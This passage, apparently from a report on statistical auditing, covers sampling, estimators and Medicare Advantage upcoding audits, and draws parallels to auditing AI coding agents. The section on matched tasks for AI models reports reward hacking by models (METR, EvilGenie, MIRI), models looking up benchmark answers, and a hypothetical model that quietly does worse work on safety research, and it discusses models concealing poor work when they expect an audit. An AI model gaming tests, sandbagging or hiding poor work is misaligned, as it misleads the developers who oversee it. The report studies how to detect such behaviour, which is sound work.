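Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the error in report *i*, or 1 for a false report and 0 for a true one, and *π<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of drawing that report. A long-task report had a 100 in 5,000 chance, or 2 percent, so each false one counts as 50. A short-task report had a 300 in 45,000 chance, so each false one counts as 150. The total is 22 × 50 + 6 × 150, which is again 2,000. Developers use the same idea in training, called inverse-propensity weighting, to scale up a correction from the audited answers.

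Very small selection probabilities can make the estimate from any one sample far off, even though the estimate is still right on average over many samples. If a risk score gives a report a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection, and the auditor draws it and finds it false, it counts as 10,000 false reports. A report with no chance of selection is worse, because no weight can make the sample represent it.

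The same formula can estimate money from a size-weighted sample. Suppose the company paid $10 million for the 50,000 reports, and the auditor draws about 400 with probability proportional to the payment. A $1,000 report then has a 4 percent chance of selection, and a $100 report has a 0.4 percent chance. If either is false, it represents $25,000 in the estimate, since $1,000 / 0.04 and $100 / 0.004 both equal $25,000. Because every wholly false report in the sample represents the same sum, the estimate varies much less than it would in an equal-probability sample, which might or might not happen to include the expensive reports. Sixteen wholly false reports would give an estimated overpayment of $400,000. Any report worth $25,000 or more goes into the sample automatically.

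This design finds overstatement well but understatement poorly. A diagnosis that a doctor forgot to record adds nothing to the payment, so a design that weights diagnoses by the money they bring in will never select it. If the auditor owes the insurer credit for such omissions, the omissions need a separate sample.

A risk-targeted design would use all 400 audits on long tasks. The auditor would find about 88 false reports and estimate that 1,100 of the 5,000 long-task reports are false, with a standard error of only about 100. But if the auditor applied the same 22 percent rate to all 50,000 reports, the estimated total would be 11,000, more than five times the true number. The 400 audits provide no information about short tasks, where there are another 900 false reports. Adding even a small random sample of short tasks would fix this and make the design stratified.

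### When reports come from the same agent

The calculations so far assume that the auditor draws reports individually from the whole list, which can be impractical. If rerunning a job means rebuilding the agent's workspace, checking 20 reports from each of 20 agents takes much less work than checking 400 drawn individually. But reports from the same agent tend to be alike. An agent that has learned to fake test logs will do it repeatedly, so its second false report adds less information than its first.

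The design effect measures the loss. For *m* reports per agent, with a correlation of *r* between reports from the same agent, it is:

*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

The correlation *r* is 0 when two reports from one agent are no more alike than two from different agents, and 1 when each agent's reports are all true or all false. With *m* = 20 and *r* = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7. The 400 reports therefore carry as much information as about 60 individually drawn ones (400 / 6.7). Xin's eight correlated verdicts were equivalent to 1.7 independent ones by the same formula.

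The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. The next table shows how the example changes if the auditor still checks 400 reports and finds 16 false ones, but draws the reports from fewer agents.

| Agents drawn | Reports from each | Design effect | Equivalent independent reports | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 400 | 1,194 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.3 | 308 | 1,081 |
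| 80 | 5 | 2.2 | 182 | 805 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.7 | 60 | Below 0 |

With 20 agents, the lower limit is negative, so an auditor who charges only the lower limit could charge only the 16 false reports found. An auditor who forgot the design effect would charge 1,194 on the same evidence. Even the corrected limit is slightly too high, because with so few agents the multiplier should be somewhat larger than 1.645.

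Two or five reports per agent is often a good compromise, because the auditor saves much of the set-up work and loses far less precision. The auditor does not know *r* before the first audit, but can use the results of one audit to estimate it when planning the next.

The design effect comes from drawing reports in clusters. If the auditor draws 400 reports one by one from the full list, the original standard error still applies, even when several come from the same agent.

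### From false reports to dollars

A count of false reports is enough if each does about the same harm. When payments differ in size, an auditor who wants money back has to estimate the total overpaid. The three common ways to do this can give very different answers from the same sample.

Suppose again that the company paid $10 million for all 50,000 reports, an average of $200. It paid $84,000 for the 400 reports in the simple random sample, an average of $210, because the sample happened to contain slightly more expensive tasks. The 16 false reports in the sample cost $3,360 and were worth nothing, so the correct payment for it was $80,640.

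The mean estimator multiplies the sample's average correct payment by the number of reports. Here that is $201.60 times 50,000, or $10.08 million, which is $80,000 more than the company paid. The auditor found only overpayments, but the estimate suggests an underpayment because the sample happened to contain expensive tasks.

The difference estimator scales up the average overpayment in the sample, which is $3,360 / 400, or $8.40 per report. Multiplying by 50,000 reports gives $420,000. This estimate is much more stable because most of the differences are zero, no matter how expensive the task was. Its standard error is *N* × *s* / √*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the overpayments in the sample. If each of the 16 false reports led to a $210 overpayment, the standard error is about $103,000 and the lower limit is about $251,000.

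The ratio estimator multiplies the share of sampled money that was overpaid by the known total paid. In the sample, $3,360 of $84,000 was overpaid, or 4 percent, so the estimated overpayment is 4 percent of $10 million, or $400,000. This method corrects for the sample's expensive tasks and works best when larger payments tend to have larger errors. It has a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. When errors have little relation to payment size, the difference estimator usually works better.

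The auditor should choose the estimator before seeing the results. In this example, choosing afterwards could move the answer by half a million dollars.

### When a few large errors dominate

The confidence interval depends on the sample fairly representing the sizes of the errors. This fails if a few errors account for most of the money. Suppose 2,000 of the 50,000 reports are false. Of these, 1,950 cost the company $100 each and 50 cost $10,000 each. The true loss is $695,000, of which $500,000 comes from the 50 expensive reports.

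About two thirds of samples include none of the 50 expensive reports. In such a sample, the auditor might find 16 false reports at $100 each and estimate a loss of $200,000, with a 90 percent interval from $119,000 to $281,000. The true loss is more than twice the upper limit, but the auditor can't tell that from the sample. If the sample includes one expensive report and 15 cheap ones, the estimate rises to $1.44 million and the interval runs from below zero to about $3.5 million. The "90 percent" interval contains the true loss in only about a third of samples.

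An auditor who charges the lower limit would almost never overcharge in this situation. But the charge would usually be around $119,000 or nothing, so most of the loss would go unrecovered. Charging the lower limit therefore benefits anyone who concentrates false claims in a few large items.

Stratifying by size solves much of the problem if the payment ledger shows which reports are expensive. Suppose 200 reports cost $10,000 each and the 50 large errors are all among them. The auditor checks all 200 and uses the remaining 200 audits on a random sample of the other 49,800 reports. This finds the full $500,000 loss from the large errors, so that part of the total has no sampling error. If 8 of the 200 sampled reports are false, they add an estimated $199,200. With the same 400 audits, the lower limit for the total is now about $586,000, nearly five times the earlier figure.

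Lower limits can also be too high when almost everything in the group is false and the sample misses the few sound records. LeadingAge's *HHS OIG Says MA Organizations Overpaid $462M* describes a May 2026 review of 97 acute stroke codes that had no matching hospital record. All 97 were unsupported. Because *p* is 1, the standard error formula gives zero, which would mean certainty that every such code is wrong. An exact calculation gives a lower limit of about 97 percent.

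The difference is small for 97 records, but it grows in smaller groups. If 95 percent of the diagnoses in a group are unsupported and the auditor draws 30, there is a 21 percent chance that all 30 are unsupported. In that case the simple formula sets the lower limit at 100 percent, above the true rate. The audited party would therefore face an excessive estimate in 21 percent of samples, not the intended 5 percent. Combining several groups reduces the problem, and exact methods avoid it when estimating counts.

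### The inspector general's Medicare Advantage audits

On 15 September 2026, HHS OIG posted two large audits of Medicare Advantage insurers, one of a HumanaChoice contract and the other of UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin (HHS OIG, *What's New*). *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) put the combined overpayments for 2020 and 2021 at almost $180 million. HumanaChoice accounted for most of that, with a refund of $131 million (Chastain, 2026, *HHS OIG*). The estimate for UnitedHealthcare was at least $46.9 million (Cathell, 2026, *Minnesota-based UnitedHealthcare overbilled Medicaid by $47 million*; the headline should say Medicare). A third audit, of UnitedHealthcare's Texas plan, followed on 28 September.

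These sums are estimates for particular diagnoses. HHS OIG says the series targets codes that earlier work had found likely to be unsupported. The agency had used the same approach to audit Humana's Louisiana contract nine months earlier, and the published figures from that audit let readers trace the estimate from the population to the refund.

The Louisiana population was 6,323 enrollee-years, according to RISE Health's *OIG audit*. An enrollee-year is one member in one payment year, so a member with a high-risk diagnosis in both 2017 and 2018 could count twice. The auditors looked only at payments tied to eight groups of diagnoses: acute stroke, heart attack, embolism, sepsis and four cancers. They drew a stratified random sample of 240 enrollee-years, about 4 percent of the population, and compared the diagnosis codes with the medical records.

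The records did not support the codes for 218 of the 240, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes Humana Health Benefit* (2025). Overpayments in the sample totaled $553,049. From this, the auditors estimated that Humana had received at least $10.5 million in overpayments over the two years.

Multiplying the average overpayment in the sample, about $2,304, by 6,323 gives $14.6 million. The official estimate is lower than that, partly because it is a lower limit. But for sampling error alone to explain the gap, the standard deviation of the overpayments would have to be about 2.6 times their average, which is implausible when nine in ten of the sampled enrollee-years contained an error. Most of the gap probably comes from stratification. If the groups with expensive errors were small but supplied a large share of the sample, the simple multiplication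 counts them too heavily, just as 28 false reports out of 400 gave too high a total in the example with long and short tasks.

The recommended refund was even lower, at $5,470,725, because the rules at the time did not allow extrapolated recoveries for 2017. HHS OIG only recommends refunds, and CMS decides whether to collect them. In an audit of a different HumanaChoice contract, the estimate was at least $27.3 million, but the recommended refund was only the $480,295 found in the sample.

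The next table compares that audit, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes That HumanaChoice (Contract H6609)*, with three others. HHS OIG covered Contract R5826 in *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes That HumanaChoice (Contract R5826)* (2022) and Contract H1036 in *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Diagnosis Codes That Humana, Inc., (Contract H1036)*, which did not single out high-risk diagnoses.

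| Contract | Diagnoses covered | Sample size | Overpaid in sample | Estimated total, at least | Estimate per dollar found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humana Louisiana | High-risk | 240 | $553,049 | $10.5 million | $19 |
| HumanaChoice H6609 | High-risk | 210 | $480,295 | $27.3 million | $57 |
| HumanaChoice R5826 | High-risk | 270 | $574,430 | $34.4 million | $60 |
| Humana H1036 | Not limited to high-risk | 200 | $249,279 | $197.7 million | $793 |

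The broad audit found less money per sampled member (about $1,246, compared with $2,304 per enrollee-year in Louisiana), but its estimate was much larger because it covered far more of the insurer's payments. The auditors also subtracted underpayments from the total. The Miami Herald reported that in some cases wrong codes had led Medicare to underpay Humana by thousands of dollars.

The last column also shows why insurers contest individual charts fiercely. In the broad audit, a reviewer's mistake about one $1,000 diagnosis could move the estimate by about $800,000.

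Like the 70 percent figure that MedPAC cites, the high error rates in these targeted audits largely reflect which diagnoses the auditors chose to check. Medical records did not support the codes for 77 percent of the sampled enrollee-years on contract R5826, and for 84 percent in a 2026 HHS OIG audit of Priority Health. Yet HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Risk-Adjustment Data* cites a CMS estimate that only 9.5 percent of all Medicare Advantage payments are improper. The audit rates are also shares of enrollee-years, whereas the CMS estimate is a share of dollars.

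Healthcare Dive calculated that the estimate of at least $6,995,522 for Coventry in 2018 and 2019 was about 0.2 percent of the $3.5 billion the insurer received. The auditors drew no sample from the rest of Coventry's diagnoses, so the estimate can't be used to judge whether the other 99.8 percent was sound.

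## Telling systematic optimization from honest error

When federal inspectors audited Humana's Louisiana contract, they found unsupported codes in 218 of 240 enrollee-years. That count is a reason to ask for money back, but it doesn't explain why the codes were wrong. An insurer with no interest in its risk scores could produce the same count if its doctors habitually wrote "stroke" for patients who had a stroke years ago and recovered. Similarly, an AI coding agent that marks unfinished jobs as done may have learned that such reports earn reward, or it may be bad at judging its own work.

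To tell optimization from honest error, an auditor has to look at the pattern of the errors as well as their number. There are four main ways to do this.

| Test | What the auditor compares | Statistic | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Errors that help the audited party and errors that hurt it | Helpful errors found, minus the number expected from honest work | Honest errors may lean one way too |
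| Concentration | Items that earn a lot and items that earn little | Difference between the two error rates | Items that earn more may be harder to get right |
| Response | Errors before and after the reward changes | Change on the affected items, minus the change on the others | Something else may change at the same time |
| Matched tasks | Tasks that are alike except for the incentive | Difference between the two error rates | The match may be poor |

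Sampling error affects all four results, so the auditor divides each by its standard error. This ratio, *z*, is rarely above 2 or below −2 by chance alone.

### Which way the errors point

Suppose an auditor reads the charts of a random sample of patients and finds 60 coding errors, 52 of which raise the insurer's payment. If honest mistakes were equally likely to go either way, the auditor would expect 30. The standard deviation of that count is √(60 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 3.87, so:

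*z* = (52 − 30) / 3.87 ≈ 5.7

Errors that went either way at random would be this lopsided less than once in 300 million audits.

But honest errors often don't split evenly. Software that copies last year's diagnoses into this year's note will leave many patients with codes for illnesses they no longer have, whoever their insurer is. If 80 percent of honest errors raise the payment, the auditor should expect 48 of the 60 to do so, and *z* falls to 1.3. The auditor can estimate this share better from the records of people who gain little from the codes, such as fee-for-service doctors, although their errors also affect Medicare Advantage payment rates, which is a separate dispute.

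The calculation also treats the 60 errors as independent. If six coders made ten each, and the directions of any two errors by the same coder have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7 and *z* drops from 5.7 to about 3.0. That is still strong evidence, but one coder's bad habit now matters much more.

### Audits that can find only one kind of error

An audit that samples only rewarded claims will produce one-sided findings even when the errors are balanced. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 members, of whom 1,000 have heart failure. Its coders are careless but neutral. They miss 100 of the cases and record heart failure for 100 members who don't have it, so the insurer submits 1,000 heart failure codes, which is the right number.

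An auditor now draws 600 of those 1,000 codes and finds that about 60 are false. All 60 favour the insurer, which gives a *z* of 7.7, higher than in the first example. Yet the coders had no bias, and the auditor could not have selected the 100 missed cases because they have no code.

If the auditor instead draws 3,000 of the 10,000 members and reads their full charts, they should expect to find 30 false codes and 30 missing ones. That takes five times as many charts, and searching a chart for a missing diagnosis takes longer than confirming a listed one. A random sample of members doesn't help if reviewers check only the codes already on file.

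The inspector general's targeted audits select an enrollee-year because it has a high-risk code, so the 218 errors from Louisiana can't be used in a direction test. An auditor who reruns only the coding agent's submissions that passed the tests has the same problem, because the reruns will uncover false passes but never correct work that the tests rejected. This is a sensible way to catch hacks, but showing that the agent's errors lean towards false passes requires auditing some of the failures too.

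### Errors where the reward is highest

If someone is shaping a record for money, errors should be more common where there is more money to gain. Suppose an auditor checks 300 codes worth more than $3,000 each and finds 36 unsupported (12 percent), then checks 300 codes worth less than $500 each and finds 15 unsupported (5 percent). The 7-point difference has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so *z* is about 3.1.

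Codes for serious illnesses pay more, but those illnesses can also be harder to diagnose and code, so honest coders might also make more errors on higher-paying codes. Comparing codes that are about equally easy to confuse but pay differently helps distinguish gaming from honest error. Acute stroke and history of stroke are a good pair because only the acute code raises the payment.

The auditor has to compare error rates, not counts. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients who once had a stroke and 20 who have just had one, and its staff pick the wrong code 5 percent of the time in both groups. They will produce 50 false acute codes and one false history code. Those counts look like blatant upcoding, even though the staff have no preference for either code.

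An even spread of errors doesn't rule out gaming by the insurer either, because if auditors are known to concentrate on expensive codes, a company may prefer to add many cheap ones.

### What happens when the reward changes

A change in the reward is more informative, because the difficulty of coding a diagnosis usually stays the same when its price goes up. The auditor needs a comparison group to account for other changes, such as new record software. Suppose the share of unsupported codes rises from 6 to 11 percent for diagnoses whose price went up, and from 5 to 6 percent for the others. The excess rise, which economists call a difference-in-differences estimate, is 5 − 1, or 4 percentage points.

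The method requires many audits. With 500 charts in each of the four groups, the standard error is about 2.3 points and *z* is only 1.8. So researchers tend to apply it to millions of routine payment records, which show how often hospitals use each code but not whether a particular code is true.

Medicare pays hospitals a set price based on the patient's diagnosis, so a hospital can earn more from the same patient by choosing a better-paid code. *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) studied a 1988 reform that produced large price changes for 43 percent of Medicare admissions. It found that hospitals responded mainly by moving patients into the codes whose prices had risen most. For-profit hospitals did this more than others.

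Dafny also found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with the diagnoses whose prices rose most, and the hospitals did not treat those patients more intensively or provide better care. If the patients had been sicker, they would probably have received more treatment, so this is good evidence that the higher prices changed what hospitals recorded. But it doesn't show that all the new codes were false, since hospitals may have had little reason to record a real complication before it raised their payment.

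Medicare Advantage recently made a similar change. Its new payment formula, V28, removed about 2,000 diagnosis codes that were especially open to strategic use. *The Game(ing) isn’t Over*, from CHIR, a health insurance research centre at Georgetown University, reports that MedPAC then lowered its estimate of coding intensity in 2025 from 16.4 to 12.5 percent. Coding intensity fell most for the insurers that had coded most aggressively.

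Most of the fall in estimated coding intensity may not be a response to the incentive, though it looks like one. A code that no longer pays drops out of the risk score even if the insurer keeps submitting it. MedPAC estimates that the formula lowers coding intensity by 2.9 percentage points in each of the three years over which it is phased in. Georgetown CHIR adds that newer data on the growth of risk scores were a dominant factor in the lower estimate. To find out whether insurers changed their behaviour, a researcher would have to count the codes they submit, including those that no longer pay.

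### The same people in two programmes

Medicare also offers a rough version of the matched-tasks test. Diagnoses raise payments in Medicare Advantage but mostly don't in fee-for-service Medicare, so the same person should have similar diagnoses in both programmes if the incentive has no effect. But nobody is enrolled in both at once, and the people who choose Medicare Advantage may be healthier or sicker than those who don't.

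Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoided this problem by looking at average risk scores in local markets across both programmes combined. If healthy people move from one programme to the other, each programme's average changes but the overall average doesn't. If private plans record more diagnoses for the same people, the overall average rises as more people join those plans. For example, if private plans code 10 percent more intensively and their market share grows from 20 to 30 percent, the overall average rises by about 1 percent.

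"Upcoding: Evidence from Medicare on Squishy Risk Adjustment" found that enrollees in private Medicare plans had risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than they would have had under fee-for-service Medicare. The estimate assumes that people weren't actually becoming sicker in the places where private plans grew fastest. It also includes extra coding whether or not the added diagnoses were accurate.

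MedPAC's 2026 estimate is more recent and much more contested. MedPAC projects that Medicare will spend $76 billion more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would on the same people in fee-for-service Medicare. Favourable selection adds $57 billion, because people who cost less than their risk scores predict are more likely to join private plans. Coding intensity adds the $22 billion mentioned earlier. Without these two effects, private plans would cost about $3 billion less than fee-for-service Medicare.

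MedPAC estimates coding intensity at about 14 percent for 2024, but insurers varied widely, with eight organizations averaging more than 20 percent above fee-for-service levels. This suggests that company practices are a large part of the explanation, since a general rise in illness would affect careful and aggressive coders alike.

Industry groups dispute both the size and the meaning of the estimate. In *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry-backed Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) relies mainly on an analysis by CMS leaders that puts coding intensity at 1.5 to 2 percent, compared with 10 percent in MedPAC's earlier work. Both figures are what remains after the government's 5.9 percent discount. But the 10 percent comes from MedPAC's 2025 report, and MedPAC lowered it to 4 percent in a report published the same day as the memo. So the current disagreement is between 4 percent and 1.5 to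 2 percent, or very roughly between $22 billion and $8–11 billion a year.

The lower figure also has a problem, which Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026) explain in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*: the CMS analysis applied the new payment formula to 2022 data and assumed that insurers would not change how they code. The analysis therefore probably overstates how much the formula helps, because insurers will likely look for diagnoses that still pay.

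The insurers' trade association made a weaker argument a year earlier. AHIP's *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025) treats CMS's decision to keep the discount at 5.9 percent as evidence that coding intensity is lower than MedPAC thinks. But CMS has never set the discount above the legal minimum, so keeping it there again is weak evidence of what the agency believes.

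A more serious objection comes from the Healthcare Leadership Council, a coalition of health companies, which argues that MedPAC mistakes differences in health for differences in coding. If Medicare Advantage members are sicker than the people MedPAC compares them with, illness explains some of the gap. Geruso and Layton's design is less exposed to this objection, and their range includes MedPAC's 14 percent, although they studied earlier years. MedPAC's estimate also depends heavily on its method. According to the council's *HLC Statement*, a new method MedPAC adopted in 2024 doubled its estimates of the effect of coding intensity.

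MedPAC's leaders have defended the method without claiming that it is exact. In a reply quoted in the USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry*, Chernew and Masi of MedPAC call the estimates "analytically challenging" and say researchers should refine their methods and compare results. *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that MedPAC's chair, Amol Navathe, defended the work to an industry audience in September 2026.

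MedPAC claims less about gaming than its critics sometimes suggest. In its report, it attributes coding intensity to both fuller documentation and fraudulent data, and accepts that the available data often can't separate them. It argues that extra coding makes payments too high whatever the cause. That is a good reason to change the payment formula, but it doesn't show that any particular insurer shaped its records for money.

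### Fuller records of real illness

The innocent explanation can be correct. Suppose a woman with early kidney disease sees a fee-for-service doctor about her knee, and the doctor records only the knee problem. After she joins a private plan, a nurse reviews her laboratory results and adds the kidney disease. Her risk score rises, but the diagnosis is true, and she may get treatment sooner. An insurer that did this for every member would fail the direction, response and matched-tasks tests if the auditor counted extra codes instead of false ones.

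Insurers organize much of the extra coding. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropy that favours lower Medicare Advantage payments, cites a MedPAC finding that about half of coding intensity comes from chart reviews and health risk assessments, which also account for much of the variation between plans. Fiedler (2026), in comments to CMS, cites an estimate that unlinked chart reviews alone raised average risk scores by 1.8 percent as of 2021. These figures show that insurers put effort into adding diagnoses to the record, but not how many of those diagnoses were wrong.

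An auditor can check whether the added diagnoses are real by drawing a random sample of them and looking for independent signs of illness, such as prescriptions or laboratory results. The auditor can also check how many unsupported codes the insurer deleted. Suppose a random audit shows that 5 percent of existing codes are unsupported, and the insurer has reviewed the charts behind 10,000 of them. A review aimed at accuracy should have removed about 500. If the insurer removed 20 and added 1,500, it was looking for revenue, even if all 1,500 additions are correct.

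### Matched tasks for AI models

AI developers can match tasks much more closely than Medicare can, because they can give a model the same work twice and change one detail. Suppose a developer gives a model the same coding tasks under two descriptions. The model completes 30 percent of them when told the work is for safety research, and 40 percent when told it is for making models more powerful. It never mentions doing worse work under the first description.

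The tasks are identical, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap. A 10-point gap is stronger evidence when there are more tasks. With 1,000 independent tasks under each description, *z* would be about 4.7, but with 100 it would be only 1.5.

An auditor using a direction test, which checks only for errors in the model's favour, would mistake this behaviour for honest failure, because doing less work lowers the model's score.

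A large gap would be good evidence that the failures were systematic, but poor evidence that the model was optimizing for reward, because this comparison varies the stated purpose of the work and not the reward for it.

One real comparison was less closely matched. METR, an independent AI evaluation group, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a collection of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it hacked in roughly 30 percent of runs, more than 43 times as often. On one RE-Bench task, the model eventually hacked in every run.

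On the RE-Bench tasks, the model could read the entire scoring function, which probably made the scoring easier to bypass and may have drawn its attention to the scoring. But METR noted that those tasks may also have been harder and that the software around the model differed. Any of these could explain part of the gap. Running each task with the scoring code visible and again with it hidden would isolate the effect of visibility.

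Hamin and Edelman describe a more closely matched comparison by the evaluation company Scale AI, which had caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many of the benchmarks, the models' performance on the same questions fell by about 15 percent. Some of that drop could have come from losing legitimate material on the site rather than the answers.

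*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming tasks, found explicit hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. It checked three detection methods against human review. An AI judge worked very well in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added little. Ambiguous cases are a problem for all the tests in this section, because the auditor has to decide which outputs are errors before comparing error rates.

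A model may also take a shortcut innocently because it doesn't realize the shortcut is off limits. Changing only the instructions can test this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports a hacking rate of 80 percent with the original prompt and 95 percent with an added request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. The increase could be due to chance if there were few runs, but a model that had merely misunderstood the task should have hacked less after the request.

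### Optimization without intent

None of these tests detects intent. Optimization doesn't require it, because training reinforces whatever scores well. MIRI describes a case at OpenAI in which a reward model (an AI model that scores another model's outputs during training) gave higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention the creatures. OpenAI then used the resulting text to train new models, and several of them mentioned creatures excessively.

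Competition between insurers can work in a similar way. MedPAC points out that higher coding intensity lets a plan offer more extra benefits and attract more members. If two insurers use different chart-review software, and one program suggests doubtful diagnoses more often, the insurer using it can grow faster even if everyone there believes the suggestions are sound. Over time, more of the market's records will come from the worse program.

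An auditor who only wants to correct payments can ignore intent, since Medicare is owed the money either way. But intent matters for punishment. The False Claims Act lets the US government recover three times its losses, but only if a company acted knowingly, which includes reckless disregard for the truth.

With AI models, the closest practical question is whether the model hides what it is doing. A developer can fix the goblin problem by correcting the reward, because the behaviour is in plain view. A model that conceals poor work may respond to a new check by hiding it better. Even an open refusal is easier to deal with, because the developer can reconsider the task or give it to someone else, whereas covertly poor work may lead the developer to false conclusions. Developers can look for concealment without settling whether a model has intentions in the human sense. One approach is to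 run matched tasks that differ only in whether the model has reason to expect an audit.

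## The dispute over extrapolated recoveries in Medicare Advantage

When an auditor finds an unsupported diagnosis, Medicare can take back the payment even if the insurer didn't mean to deceive. Its authority to take back money for diagnoses nobody has examined is much less settled. CMS has been trying to do this in Medicare Advantage since 2010. A court struck down its last rule in 2025, and the agency proposed another in November 2026.

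Insurers object to the way CMS made the rule, to the precision of its estimates, and to the payment rates behind them. CMS can fix a procedural fault by asking for comments again and an imprecise estimate by drawing a larger sample, but the complaint about payment rates would remain even if auditors read every chart.

### From the 2012 method to the 2026 proposal

For many years RADV auditors checked a sample of an insurer's members, and CMS took back only the overpayments found in that sample, which were small. *Brief for Appellants* (Shumate, Raab and Shaw, 2026), the government's filing in the current appeal, puts overpayments for unsupported diagnoses at more than $10 billion a year. CMS paused the audits to develop a better method, and in 2010 it suggested applying the sample's error rate to the insurer's whole contract.

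Some insurers replied that this would leave them underpaid, because CMS calculates its payment rates from unaudited fee-for-service claims. CMS partly gave way in its final method, which Crowell & Moring's *CMS Announces and Solicits Comments on Expanded RADV Audit Methodology*, a law firm's summary, dates to 24 February 2012. The method kept extrapolation but added a fee-for-service adjuster, a deduction from each recovery to allow for coding errors in the data behind the rates. CMS left the size of the deduction to a later study and has never applied one in an audit it has issued.

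The study, released in 2018, found no need for an adjuster, and that November CMS proposed to extrapolate without one. According to the consultancy Avalere's *Overview and Implications of CMS's Proposed Changes to MA RADV*, the agency wanted to apply this to audits of payments as far back as 2011. After more than four years of argument, CMS (2023) issued a final rule that allowed extrapolation without an adjuster, but only from payment year 2018 onwards. For earlier years, it would collect only the overpayments it had found in the samples.

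Humana challenged the rule in *Humana v. Becerra*. On 25 September 2025, a federal district court in Texas vacated, or cancelled, the rule. The government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, on 21 November and filed its main brief in March 2026. The insurers' trade association and its allies filed a brief supporting Humana in late May 2026.

CMS kept auditing in the meantime. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Doubles Down on RADV Audit Changes* describes a memo of 27 January 2026 in which the agency told insurers that audits for payment years 2020 to 2024 would largely go ahead. According to The HCC Operator's *Issue #3* (2026), a vendor's newsletter, CMS audited 492 contracts for payment year 2021, compared with 60 plans a year before. EY (2026) reported that CMS still planned to buy AI technology for the audits. Some insurers already use AI to search charts for diagnoses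 to add, so both insurers and CMS may soon use software for much of this work.

CMS gave insurers until 28 August 2026 to submit medical records for payment year 2020, but Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* reports that the agency had not yet decided whether to extrapolate or to collect only the overpayments in the sample. For a large contract, almost all of the money depends on that decision. In HHS OIG's broad audit of Humana, the extrapolated estimate was almost 800 times the overpayments found in the sample.

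On 16 November 2026 CMS proposed changes to the audits as part of a much larger anti-fraud rule, the Comprehensive Regulations to Uncover Suspicious Healthcare, or CRUSH. EconoTimes reports that the agency expects to collect an average of about $9 billion per payment year from the audit changes and will take comments until 19 January 2027. Most of the rule concerns other matters. *CMS issues proposed rule on program integrity for Medicare, MA, Medicaid, CHIP* (2026), a summary by the pharmacists' association NCPA, lists new grounds for expelling providers from Medicare and a requirement that Medicare Advantage insurers report suspected fraud.

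The $9 billion estimate makes sense only with extrapolation. If CMS audited 492 contracts and found about $250,000 in each sample, as HHS OIG did in that audit of Humana, the samples would yield about $123 million, less than a seventieth of the estimate. The audits also seem to be the most valuable part of the rule. Vaidya (2026), in *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*, reports that CMS expects the whole rule to save $90 billion over ten years, which ten payment years at $9 billion would equal.

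Mark (2026) says in an investment blog post, *What the hell is happening to UnitedHealth?*, that CMS wants to reopen records back to 2018. If that is right, the new rule would cover the same years as the old one, and insurers could again object that CMS was changing the terms of payments it had already made. Investors seem to have taken the threat seriously. Humana's shares fell about 13 percent on 18 November and UnitedHealth's about 10 percent, according to a promotional release quoted in EconoTimes' *UnitedHealth, Humana, CVS Shares Fall After CMS Audit Proposal* (2026). CMS has not set a date for a final rule.

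### What the Texas court decided

The court vacated the 2023 rule because of how CMS had explained it. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and let the public comment before making it final. Medicare law also requires a provision of the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal before it can take effect, which roughly means that a careful reader of the proposal could have anticipated it.

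In 2018 CMS gave two reasons for dropping the adjuster. It had found in a study that none was needed, and it argued that even if the payment rates were too low, letting insurers keep money for unsupported diagnoses was the wrong way to correct them. By 2023 the agency had stopped relying on the study. It argued instead that "actuarial equivalence", the legal requirement behind the insurers' complaint, does not apply to audit recoveries. Under this requirement, CMS must adjust payments for members' health so that an insurer receives about what traditional Medicare would expect to spend on the same people.

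The court held that insurers could not reasonably have anticipated this legal argument from the proposal. Shumate and colleagues reply that the outcome was the same in the proposed and final rules, since neither included an adjuster. In their view, the "logical outgrowth" test applies to what a rule does, not to the agency's reasons for it. They also point out that in June 2019 CMS asked for comments on whether the actuarial equivalence clause required or prohibited an adjuster. The court thought that request was too vague to warn anyone.

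America's Health Insurance Plans' *Amicus Brief* (2026) argues that the public never had a chance to comment on the decision to reject actuarial equivalence as a matter of law. The 2019 request for comments makes this hard to accept in full. But the insurers have a practical grievance, because they spent years preparing criticisms of a study that CMS then set aside.

The court did not rule on Humana's other claims, that leaving out the adjuster was unlawful and that CMS had no authority to reach back to payment year 2018. It also did not find that extrapolation is unreliable. Whichever side wins the appeal, CMS could therefore fix the fault the court identified by issuing a new proposal with a full explanation, but insurers could then bring the undecided claims again.

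### Objections to the estimate

An extrapolated charge depends on the sample, but CMS declined to fix a sampling or extrapolation method in its 2023 rule, as JD Supra's *CMS's Final Rule on Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation* explains. The agency would use any statistically valid method that suited a particular audit, and would describe its extrapolation method in memos to insurers. Avalere notes that the choice of plans, the sampling criteria and the sample size had all changed over the years.

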